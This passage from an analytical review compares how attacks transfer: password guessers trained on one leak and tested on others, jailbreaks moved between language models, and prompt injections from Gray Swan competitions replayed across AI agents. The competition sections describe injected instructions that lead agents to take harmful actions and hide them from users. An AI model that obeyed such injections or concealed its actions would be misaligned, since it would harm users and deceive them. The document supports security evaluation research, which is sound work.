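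Researchers also differ on whether to count distinct passwords or users. Yang and colleagues count users by leaving duplicates in their test sets. *SE#PCFG* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports results both ways. In its count of users, FLA trained on a Gmail leak guesses 70% of RockYou accounts with up to five billion guesses. In MAYA, FLA trained on RockYou itself guesses 60% of RockYou's distinct passwords with 500 million guesses. Dividing the first figure by the second would give a retention of 116%, which is meaningless because the two studies count different things and allow different numbers of guesses.

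Yang and colleagues also estimate success statistically instead of generating the guesses, so they can compare guessers at 10²⁵ guesses. At that number, their own guesser, KAPG, beat three older ones by wider margins across sites than within a site. An attacker making a trillion guesses per second would need more than 300,000 years to reach 10²⁵. Wang and colleagues checked such an estimate for their own guesser against a real run and found a gap of up to 17.79%, so they counted actual guesses in all their tests.

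### Whether similar sites give better results

A measure of similarity that predicted transfer could help an evaluator judge which untested sites a result applies to. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *Similarities* by comparing eight leaks and four guessing methods. Differences between the datasets affected success more than differences between the methods did. The best of their eight measures was similarity of structure, meaning the patterns in which people combine letters, digits and symbols. Its rank correlation with success was 0.754, where 1 would mean that a more similar source always gave a higher success rate and 0 would mean that there was no such tendency. The correlation for similarity of length was 0.284.

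A reviewer of the paper by Xie and colleagues objected that the four methods were outdated and that practitioners already knew the main finding. The first objection is only partly fair, since one of the four was FLA, which outperformed newer guessers in MAYA. A more serious limitation is that the correlations are with success rather than retention. When a site's users choose weak passwords, every guesser does well, whether or not its source was similar. FLA's success rate was 31.53% from RockYou to LinkedIn and 45.09% in the other direction, and a measure that gives the pair a single similarity score cannot predict both figures.

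Wang and colleagues provide a larger matrix, with four sources and 13 targets. They trained their own guesser, which takes account of the meaning of words and numbers inside passwords, on one leak from each of four language groups. These are the average shares of users whose passwords it guessed, in percent:

| Trained on | Chinese targets | English targets | German targets | French targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
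| CSDN (Chinese) | 71.73 | 41.36 | 43.10 | 46.24 |
| Gmail (labelled English) | 58.31 | 52.10 | 58.19 | 59.32 |
| Eyeem (German) | 63.38 | 52.76 | 61.39 | 59.76 |
| A mixed French leak | 57.85 | 53.10 | 61.30 | 61.17 |

The Chinese source does much better than the others on Chinese sites and much worse everywhere else. The other three sources perform almost equally well on European-language sites. For example, the German source leads the French one by 0.09 points on German targets. Sharing a language doesn't guarantee a good result. The Chinese source guessed 77% of passwords on one Chinese gaming site but 56% on Dodonew, a Chinese shopping and gaming site.

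On English sites, training on the French leak worked slightly better than training on the Gmail leak, which was labelled English. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mixed backgrounds of English-language sites' users, and they note that the French leak resembled the English ones more closely than the Gmail leak did. The Gmail leak may instead have been mislabelled, since Corrias and colleagues list a 2014 Gmail leak of similar size as Russian. If both teams used the same file and it came mainly from Russian speakers, the result is not surprising, because the comparison was between a French source and a Russian one.

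The guesser's success varied far more with the target than with the source. Averaged over all 13 targets, it ranged from 54% to 59% depending on the source. Averaged over the four sources, it ranged from 32% on 000webhost to 70% on RockYou. None of the 13 targets also served as a source, so there are no reference attacks, and the matrix alone cannot show whether a low score reflects a hard target or a poor match between source and target. The MAYA figures suggest that both reasons apply to 000webhost. FLA trained on the site's own passwords guesses only 32% of them, and FLA trained on RockYou or LinkedIn achieves less than 60% of that rate.

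Password similarity predicted poor results for one target. Before running any guesses, Wang and colleagues had found that users of the genealogy site MyHeritage built their passwords differently from users of every other site in the set. Guessers trained on each of the four sources then did poorly on MyHeritage, guessing between 33% and 42% of its passwords.

### Following the same people from site to site

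All the tests so far compare groups of users. When the same password occurs in two unconnected leaks, nobody can tell whether one person used it twice or two strangers chose it independently. In targeted studies, researchers can distinguish these cases by matching accounts that share an email address.

In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) tested their guesser, PassLLM, on 11 leaks. They used one untargeted setting and three targeted ones, in which the attacker knows a person's details, a password from another account, or both. With personal details alone, PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of common users within 100 guesses. The top of that range is two and a half times the bottom, so no single rate describes common users.

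Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, studied how to guess a person's password from an old one. They set up 13 tests using 12 collections of leaked passwords, dated 2011 to 2021 and containing 4.8 billion entries. In one test, they trained their guesser, KNNGuess, on people with accounts on both LinkedIn and Twitter, so that it learned how a person's two passwords tend to be related. They then gave it the LinkedIn passwords of people who also had accounts on MathWay, a site that helps with mathematics homework, and had it guess their MathWay passwords. Such a test transfers both the person's old password and what the guesser has learned about how other people alter theirs.

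Within 100 guesses, KNNGuess succeeded for 25.40% of common users and 10.26% of those whom Li and Wang call security-savvy. Both figures leave out everyone who used exactly the same password on both sites. If s is the share of those people and c is the success rate among the rest, then

success among all linked users = s + (1 − s) × c

because an attacker's first guess is the old password itself. In the tests on common users, s averages about 29%, which gives 47%, in line with the 47.10% that Li and Wang report for everyone. For the security-savvy group the full figure is 26.61%. Most of the success among people who did change their passwords comes early: ten guesses are enough for 19.72% of the common users.

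Li and Wang use the name "security-savvy" for tests whose target is 000webhost, or a mixture that includes it, on the grounds that web administrators use the service. In another test, they start from people's 000webhost passwords and guess their LinkedIn passwords, but they count those people as common users, so the name describes the site more than its users. 000webhost's rule that passwords must contain both letters and digits could also explain the lower rate, since anyone whose usual password lacked one or the other had to change it.

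Small differences between guessers also deserve some caution. *Pass2Edit* (2023) reported rates of 24.2% and 11.7% for an earlier guesser of this kind, but Li and Wang got 23.46% and 9.67% when they tested it themselves. For the security-savvy group, those two results are about two points apart, while KNNGuess's lead over the older guesser is 0.59 points. The choice of leaks can affect the success rate more than an improvement in the guesser does.

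With linked accounts, researchers can compare the same people's passwords on different sites, which separate leaks don't allow. They can measure how many people reuse a password unchanged, how many alter it, and how much knowing the old password helps an attacker. With separate leaks, a high success rate on a new site could mean that its users have similar habits to those in the training leak or that many of them are the same people, and these call for different defences. A site can discourage common patterns with a strength meter, but a strong password that has already leaked from another site will pass that check.

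The method misses anyone with an account on only one of the two sites, and anyone who gave each site a different email address. People who use separate addresses may well use separate passwords, in which case password reuse is more common among the linked accounts than among everyone who uses both sites. The linked group can also be small. The test from LinkedIn to MathWay covered 163,847 accounts, about 1% of those in the MathWay leak.

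How a file was compiled can matter as much as whose passwords are in it. Li and Wang also used two huge compilations of leaks from many sites, called 4iQ and COMB. In the test pairs, 4.94% of people in 4iQ used the same password twice, compared with 34.44% in COMB. People's habits probably don't differ sevenfold between two worldwide collections. The gap may exist because a compiler deleted repeated combinations of address and password, which would also have removed most of the evidence of reuse.

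### Old files, readable passwords and a few sites

The passwords in MAYA leaked between 2009 and 2016, and the newest ones in the matrix by Wang and colleagues leaked in 2018. The 2020 list that Anand and colleagues used comes from a public collection of wordlists, so 2020 may be when someone compiled the list rather than when people chose the passwords. In the survey by Mori and colleagues, at most about 16% of participants in any of the three countries used a password generator. If more people use one today, the guessing success rates measured on these old files are too high for current sites. A correct password also no longer guarantees access if a site asks for a second proof of identity, a point the reviewer raised against Xie and colleagues.

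Nearly all of the tests need readable passwords, and some sites, like RockYou, stored them that way. If a site stored hashes instead, the readable file contains only passwords that somebody had already cracked, so the strongest are missing and every guesser's success rate comes out too high. Retention could come out too high or too low, depending on whether a local or a foreign guesser would have found more of the missing passwords.

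One of the 13 tests by Li and Wang avoids this problem. The target was RedMart, an online supermarket in Singapore whose leaked passwords were still hashed, so passwords that nobody could guess stayed in the count. Of the 6,858 linked accounts, 16.7% had the same password on RedMart and 000webhost. KNNGuess again came first, but its lead over another guesser, PointerGuess, was 112%, compared with an average of 19% in the 12 tests on readable passwords. One small site is not enough to show whether the hashes or the shop's customers caused the larger lead.

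The studies also use the same few leaks. Corrias and colleagues, Anand and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all use RockYou, and LinkedIn, 000webhost, Taobao and the Chinese programmers' forum CSDN each appear in more than one study. When two of these teams agree, their results may therefore come from the same users. Training on each of three sites and testing on the other two gives six cross-site results, but these cover only three populations, however many guessers are tested or guesses allowed.

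## Laboratory tests of jailbreaks on models they were not made for

In 2023, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues developed jailbreak texts on open models, which anyone can download and inspect. They reported that some also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) put the effect at around 24% on their scale of harmful and helpful answers, across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

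Later researchers found transfer to be much less reliable. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that it is inconsistent and hard to predict, especially when the target model has had heavy safety training. They cite, among others, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024). *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness that includes its own tests, used several methods to make harmful prompts on one model and tried them on others. The method that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Researchers now mostly ask which jailbreaks transfer, and between which models.

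### The same jailbreaks on 20 models

Angell and colleagues applied 33 types of jailbreak from an existing benchmark to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They ran every input ten times on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An automated judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored each of the roughly two million answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

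The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. The source is only the model whose scores the researchers used to predict results on the target, since nobody developed the 33 types on these models for the test. The study therefore has no reference attacks, and its results can't be used to calculate retention.

Angell and colleagues summarise the ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, in two ways:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

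success = the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

A jailbreak's strength is the average score of its answers, which measures how reliably it works, and its success is the score of its most harmful answer. An input that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. An input that gets ten mediocre answers, each scored 0.6, has 0.6 on both. The researchers used strength on the source model to predict success on the target model, and counted the target as jailbroken if its highest score was at least 0.5. Both example inputs meet that threshold.

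To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless instructions. A model converts each instruction into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and instructions that the model treats as alike get similar lists. For each instruction, the researchers found the 100 others with the closest representations, its nearest neighbours. They did this separately in each model and then calculated

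similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model

For example, with three neighbours instead of 100, one model might place a question about bread closest to questions about cake, soup and pizza, while another places it closest to questions about cake, soup and chess. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the similarity for that question is 0.5. Because the instructions are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how either model refuses.

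The last ingredient is a measure of how well strength on the source predicts success on the target. Angell and colleagues used the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that an input that succeeds on the target had a higher strength on the source than an input that fails there, when both are picked at random. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every success ranked above every failure. Here is an invented example with five inputs and three targets:

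| Input | Strength on source | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 2 | 0.7 | fails | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | 0.6 | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| 4 | 0.3 | fails | succeeds | fails |
| 5 | 0.1 | fails | fails | fails |

Target X has two successes and three failures, which make six success-failure pairs. Input 1 outranks all three failures and input 3 outranks two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The ranking is perfect on Y and Z, so both have an AUROC of 1, although four of the five inputs succeed on Y and only one succeeds on Z. A high AUROC shows that the source is a good guide to which jailbreaks will work best on the target, but not to how many will work.

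Angell and colleagues found no pair of highly similar models with a low AUROC, while some dissimilar pairs had high values and others low ones. An evaluator therefore has some reason to expect the same jailbreaks to be the dangerous ones when an untested model closely resembles a tested one, but can't rule this out when the two are dissimilar.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the researchers conclude that it strengthens as models grow. They have very little evidence for this, because only six of the 20 models are that large and three of those six are successive releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. The similarity measure has no direction, so the researchers averaged each pair's AUROC over both directions, which leaves 15 pairs among the six models and 190 among all 20. They also took the representations from four-fifths of the way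 through each model's layers because similarity measured there predicted transfer best, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

A ranking can also carry over simply because some types of jailbreak and some requests work well on all models, rather than because the models are similar. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the same prompts tended to be the most effective across models, although each model had its own overall level of vulnerability. After the researchers removed the effects of the jailbreak template and the behaviour requested, average agreement fell to 0.421 between models trained by the same recipe and 0.365 between models trained by different ones, so sharing a recipe made only a modest difference to the remaining agreement.

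Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes transfer by making one model more similar to another, and transfer between them increased. The later version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026), also reports that jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transfer far more often than those written in cipher. The paper attributes this difference to natural language using representations that models share. Differences in ability could also contribute, since a small model that can't read a cipher can't comply with a request written in it.

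### Image jailbreaks that worked on one model only

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can put the jailbreak in a picture. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such an image also works on other models. They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves, and made images to attack each of 30 models. Every image worked on the model it was made for, across many different harmful requests, and had little or no effect on any other.

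Images did not transfer even when two models shared a language model or a component for processing pictures, and safety training of the language model made no difference. The researchers also made images against three groups of eight models, targeting all eight in a group at once. These images worked on every model in their group and on none outside it.

All the models were easy to jailbreak directly, so hard targets don't explain why the attacks rarely worked on other models. In the terms used for password guessers, the reference attacks were strong and retention was close to zero. Few jailbreak studies can separate the strength of the reference attacks from retention this clearly.

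Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between near-copies of a single model. Three of the copies started out identical to the attacked model and then received additional training data. On these, the score for harmful and helpful answers, which the model Claude 3 Opus assigned, rose from about 15% without the attack to between 40% and 60%. On the attacked model it reached about 87.5%. If the attacked model also began at about 15%, the image kept between a third and two-thirds of its effect:

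(40 − 15) / (87.5 − 15) = 34%

(60 − 15) / (87.5 − 15) = 62%

In another test, the researchers made an image against a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on the same model after three passes. The image raised the score by only about 10 points, from about 30% with no attack to about 40%, so ordinary further training had removed most of its effect. The 40% alone is almost half of 87.5%, so subtracting the no-attack score matters here. One near-copy, trained in two stages instead of one, showed no transfer.

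Schaeffer and colleagues say that they failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious efforts, but that such attacks may well exist and that other ways of making the images might have given quite different results. They cite a 2024 report by Niu and colleagues of image jailbreaks that did transfer between open models, though they point to differences between the studies. Gupta and colleagues note that Rando and colleagues, also in 2024, independently failed to find transfer. The evidence is good that image jailbreaks of the kind tested rarely transfer, but it is much weaker for image jailbreaks in general.

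### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

Text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between models, but these image jailbreaks almost never did. To explain the difference, Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, propose that attacks that change a model's input can transfer because every model receives the same input. In their account, attacks that change a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

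They begin with a simple network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

output = w · φ(x)

A second network holds the same numbers in rotated form and adjusts its weights to compensate, so the two give identical outputs for every input. Anything an attacker does to the input has the same effect on both. But suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers δ directly to the representation. The outputs then change by

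first network: w · δ

second network: w · Qδ

where Q is the rotation between them. With only two numbers, let w and δ both be (1, 0). The first network's output rises by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, it changes δ to (0, 1), and the second network's output does not move at all.

For a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second network in the wrong direction as in the right one. The average size of its effect, relative to that of the strongest attack on the first network, is roughly √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of values in each representation. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, H is 4,096 and the ratio is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

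In experiments on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, changes to the raw picture were about as effective on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, or slightly less. Changes to the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. On eight language models, attacks that acted directly on internal representations rather than on the text had almost no effect on models other than the one attacked. However, these attacks transferred consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of further training.

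Images fit this account only if they are treated as attacks on a model's internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, argues for treating them this way because text reaches every model as the same units, while each vision-language model has its own connector that converts pictures into internal representations before they reach the language model. This accounts well for the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, since two models can contain the same language model and still fail to share an image jailbreak if their connectors differ. Schaeffer and colleagues had also suspected the connector, because transfer failed on a near-copy made with two-stage training, which amounts to giving the connector a different starting point.

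They also suggested that an image has enough freedom to exploit details that only one model has. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of the kind in the 2023 report, but about 10 to the power of two million possible images. The tests on language models do not show which explanation is right, because the internal attacks in those tests also had far more freedom than text. The classifier test counts in favour of Gupta and colleagues' explanation, because attacks on raw pictures had plenty of freedom and still transferred, although those classifiers were as alike as separately trained networks can be.

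The distinction between attacks on inputs and attacks on representations explains less about text. In the study by Angell and colleagues, many pairs of dissimilar models did not share jailbreaks, even though all 10,329 inputs were text. If attacks on inputs always transferred, every pair would have shared them. Gupta and colleagues also found uneven transfer when they made jailbreak texts against pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. A single text could succeed 100% of the time on one target and never on another, with some sign of better transfer between models that contained the same language model. The proof by Gupta and colleagues assumes that the two networks give the same output for every input. Real models differ in which requests they refuse, and those differences decide whether a jailbreak transfers. The distinction helps to show when transfer is possible, but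 an evaluator still has to measure how much occurs.

Both studies link transfer to similarity, but they mean different things by similarity. A rotation leaves all distances between representations unchanged, so every instruction keeps the same nearest neighbours. The two networks in the proof would therefore score 1, the maximum, on the measure that Angell and colleagues used, even though an attack on the internal representation would usually fail to transfer between them. Neighbour overlap may help predict whether text jailbreaks transfer, but its predictions for images could be badly wrong.

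The two similarity measures that Gupta and colleagues used gave conflicting results for some independently developed models. Average cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the representations, was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 Llama versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) was above 0.99 for the Llama versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. The claim that similar models share weaknesses is therefore hard to apply to a new model until researchers agree on a measure and test it on models that were not used to choose it.

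### What goes with success for nonsense suffixes

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of attack as the 2023 report, a short string of nonsense added to the end of a harmful request. They used four open models, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried every suffix on the 99 questions it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs of suffix and question per model.

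Most of these tests measure whether a jailbreak made for one request works for another request on the same model. The tests between models cover only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction.

Success correlated most strongly with how far a suffix moved the model's internal state away from the pattern that normally accompanies refusal. When this shift was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2 and 35 times as high on Llama 2. Similarity of meaning between the two questions mattered much less, accounting for under 5% of the variation on every model. When the researchers analyzed all the factors together, other movements of the internal state were associated with more success on two models and less on the other two.

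These correlations help describe transfer but are of limited use for predicting it. To measure the shift, someone has to run the suffix on the model and read its internal state, and at that point they could just read the model's answer. Outsiders can't measure the shift on a closed model.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, where successes were so rare that the researchers found no significant correlates of success. Qwen was also vulnerable to more suffixes made on Qwen itself than Llama 3.2 was to its own. So at least part of the difference in transfer comes from Qwen being an easier target, much as FLA trained on LinkedIn passwords guessed more RockYou passwords than LinkedIn ones.

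The same caution applies to *SoK*, which divides a jailbreak's success on the target by its success on the source. For several methods the average ratio was above 1, so the jailbreaks did better on models they were not made for. Like the 79% that Anand and colleagues reported for their password guesser, this ratio is not compared with a reference attack. The most likely reason for a value above 1 is that the targets had weaker safeguards. *SoK* warns, based on this imbalance, that attackers who gain access to an advanced model can use it to prepare attacks on weaker ones.

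### How the number of answers changes the result

A model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, most inputs got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five got both a 0 and a 1. For about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75. A researcher who collects one answer per input will record many of these inputs as failures on one run and successes on the next.

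The number of answers changes how much transfer a study finds, even if the researchers treat source and target alike. Suppose each answer to a jailbreak has a 30% chance of being harmful on model A and a 10% chance on model B. With one answer per input, the success rates are 30% and 10%, so B's rate is a third of A's. With ten answers, and a success whenever any of them is harmful, the rates become

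A: 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

B: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

and B's rate is now two-thirds of A's. Nothing about the models or the jailbreaks has changed.

Researchers often introduce a different error by testing on the target only the jailbreaks that succeeded on the source. Suppose they try 100 texts once each on model A, and each text has a 30% chance of success. About 30 will succeed. If the researchers then run those 30 on an exact copy of A, about nine will succeed, and it will look as if 70% of the effect was lost between two identical models. The remedy is to run the 30 again on A as well. The share that succeed again is called the rerun rate. Here it is about 30%, the same as on the copy, so the entire apparent loss came from selecting texts that had succeeded by luck.

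*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* avoids this problem by splitting each model's answers in half. The researchers used one half to find the 10% of prompts to which a model was most vulnerable. They then divided another model's average vulnerability on those prompts by the first model's average in the other half. The ratio was 0.994 for the most closely matched pairs, which the researchers call twins, 0.931 for other pairs trained by the same recipe, and 0.918 for pairs trained by different recipes. Within this set of models, the most dangerous prompts for one model were nearly as dangerous for another, though models from rival companies probably differ more.

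### How the judge changes the result

Angell and colleagues found in their own work that weak judges often mark an answer as a successful jailbreak because the model did not refuse, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. They warn that this greatly overstates transfer. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a judge whose accuracy varies between models can make two equally vulnerable models look different. A judge that is equally accurate on both models can mislead as well. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures on each model, and the true success rates are 60% on the source and 5% on the target. By their formula, the measured rates are

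source: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

target: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%

The jailbreaks actually kept 5/60 of their success, or 8%, but the measured figures give 14/58, or 24%. Counting some failed attempts as successes barely changes the measured success rate on a source model where most attempts succeed, but these errors can account for most of the recorded successes on a target model where most attempts fail. Studies of transfer often involve this combination of source and target.

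Judges that researchers actually use can be far less accurate than this. For *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people reviewed 500 answers without knowing how the automated judges had scored them. When a judge called Granite marked answers from one small Qwen model as jailbreaks, the reviewers considered only 14% of them harmful. The figure was 79% for the judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests, and 88% for answers that both judges had marked. If each judge reported a 50% success rate on that model, Granite would have correctly marked seven harmful answers in every hundred and the HarmBench judge about 40, not counting any harmful answers they missed.

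Ball and colleagues also compared their judge with people and found 98.65% agreement. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many of the checked answers were real jailbreaks. If only 2% were, a judge that marked every answer as a failed jailbreak would agree with people 98% of the time. For a study of transfer, the judge's false positive and false negative rates on each target would be more useful.

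### Older models and texts that never change

Researchers prefer open models for these tests because they can run every input on every model under the same conditions and look inside the models, and because others can repeat the work years later on the same versions. *Escaping Alignment* also cites computing costs and commercial providers' terms of service as reasons for leaving out frontier models.

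These results come mostly from old and fairly small models. The newest models Angell and colleagues tested date from 2024, and Ball and colleagues included Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023. Angell and colleagues note that they did not test, among other systems, models that handle images or models that look up documents before answering. The tests also leave out the filters that commercial products put around the model. The studies are therefore better evidence about why jailbreaks transfer than about how often they transfer today.

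Developers may already have trained their models to refuse well-known jailbreaks. When tested on these jailbreaks, two models may then fail on the same inputs because their developers prepared for the same tests, and this agreement might not extend to unpublished jailbreaks.

Replaying fixed texts also leaves out a real attacker's ability to rewrite a failed attack or try something else. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model trained to write prompt injections against one 2026 model also succeeded against six others it had never been trained against. The attacker's skill transferred, and it could write new text for each target. Low success for old texts on a new model is therefore weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who adapts. This applies to both trained models and human attackers, including the people whose attacks public competitions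 collect and replay across frontier models.

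## Public competitions in which attacks on one AI model are replayed on others

In a public red-teaming competition, developers allow outsiders to attack their AI models, and the organisers pay for successful attacks. Unlike in most laboratory tests, participants can attack current commercial models and rewrite an attack until it works. The organisers can then replay the successful attacks, unchanged, on every model in the competition. The AI-security company Gray Swan has published replay results from two competitions held in 2025.

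### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

In a month-long competition in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. Participants could type to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read, so the results combine jailbreaks with prompt injections. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's own average success rate is 12.7%, presumably because it divides successes by user sessions, which can contain several attempts.

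The organisers used a stricter automated judge to filter the successful attacks, then chose up to five for each combination of scenario and model. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Attacks that had worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. The weakest models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source.

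*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the challenge, puts the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model, and concludes that an injection that works in the wild will probably affect other agents too. But at those rates, a single injection would fail on a given new model at least half the time. The conclusion is fairer for an attacker with a collection of injections, since one try was enough to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models.

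### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next competition covered only indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled one passage of something the agent would read, such as an email or web page, and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for.

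In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer also hid this from the user. A program checked the action and an AI judge scored the answer. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions.

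The results are for models rather than finished products, because the organisers asked companies to switch off the filters normally used with them. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning on most models that offered it. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack, which a real attacker seldom could. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

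For the replay, they took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. Models that can't process images skipped the 230 attacks on computer-use agents, leaving nearly 40,000 replays. These are some of the results, by the model that each attack had originally beaten:

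| Attacks that had beaten | Number replayed | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun rate) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack in the competition, and attacks that had succeeded against it worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on many of the weaker models but not on Opus. More generally, Dziemian and colleagues found that nearly every model was more vulnerable to attacks that had succeeded against more robust models.

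Opus may have followed some injected instructions despite the 0%. An attack that led to the harmful action usually counted as a failure if Opus's answer left a visible trace of it. When Opus took the harmful action during the competition, it also met the remaining criteria, such as hiding the action, only about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The matrix therefore probably understates how often harmful actions transferred to Opus.

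### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 8.5% in one test and 45% in the other

In the competition, 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, the highest rate for any model. In the replay, 45% succeeded. The replay rate was higher because the replay used only texts that had already succeeded against at least one model, while the competition rate includes all failed attempts.

Of the 2,679 replayed attacks, 344 had already succeeded against Gemini, but these can account for only a small part of the difference. Even if all 344 had worked again, the other 2,335 would still have had a success rate of about 37% against Gemini.

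Including the attacks that had already worked on Opus had a larger effect on its replay rate. The reported rate of 2.5% corresponds to about 67 successes. At least half of those 44 earlier attacks worked again, which accounts for at least 22 of the successes. Without them, the rate would have been at most 1.7%.

The choice of attacks also affects the ranking. Gemini was the most vulnerable model in the competition, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) had higher attack success rates in the replay. Attacks on Gemini had worked especially well in computer-use scenarios, where 16.2% succeeded, but only 9% of the replayed attacks came from those scenarios. The replay also used more attacks developed against weak models than against robust ones. Since attacks developed against robust models transfer better, including more from Claude and fewer from Qwen would have raised the attack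 success rates for most models.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against the model on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong injections. That adds a third single-attempt success rate to the 0.5% from the competition and the 2.5% above. Each rate depends on how the attacks were chosen, so none measures how often prompt injections in general succeed against Opus 4.5.

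### What the rerun rate adds

Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the model each had originally beaten. At least 50% succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the rate as similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. Some of the original successes were lucky, and the organisers reran each attack only once.

Readers should therefore compare each cell with the source model's rerun rate, not with 100%. If attacks succeed 55% of the time when rerun on Opus and 44% of the time on another model, they are 80% as effective on that model (44/55).

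To calculate retention, evaluators need the target's rerun rate, because the attacks that had beaten the target serve as the reference attacks:

retention = success of the transferred attacks on the target / rerun rate on the target

If attacks developed on Opus succeed 81% of the time on a target, and attacks developed on that target succeed 60% of the time when replayed on it, retention is 135% (81/60). Attacks developed on a harder model can do better than the target's own because a participant who has beaten a weak model has little reason to improve the text. The reference attacks in this matrix are therefore not the best that people could have made on each target, and retention would be lower against stronger reference attacks.

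Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that trying each attack only once can give unreliable results. With several tries, they could have separated attacks that work on a model half the time from those that work always or never. An average over many attacks hides this difference, which matters to an attacker who can retry the same text.

### How precise one cell is

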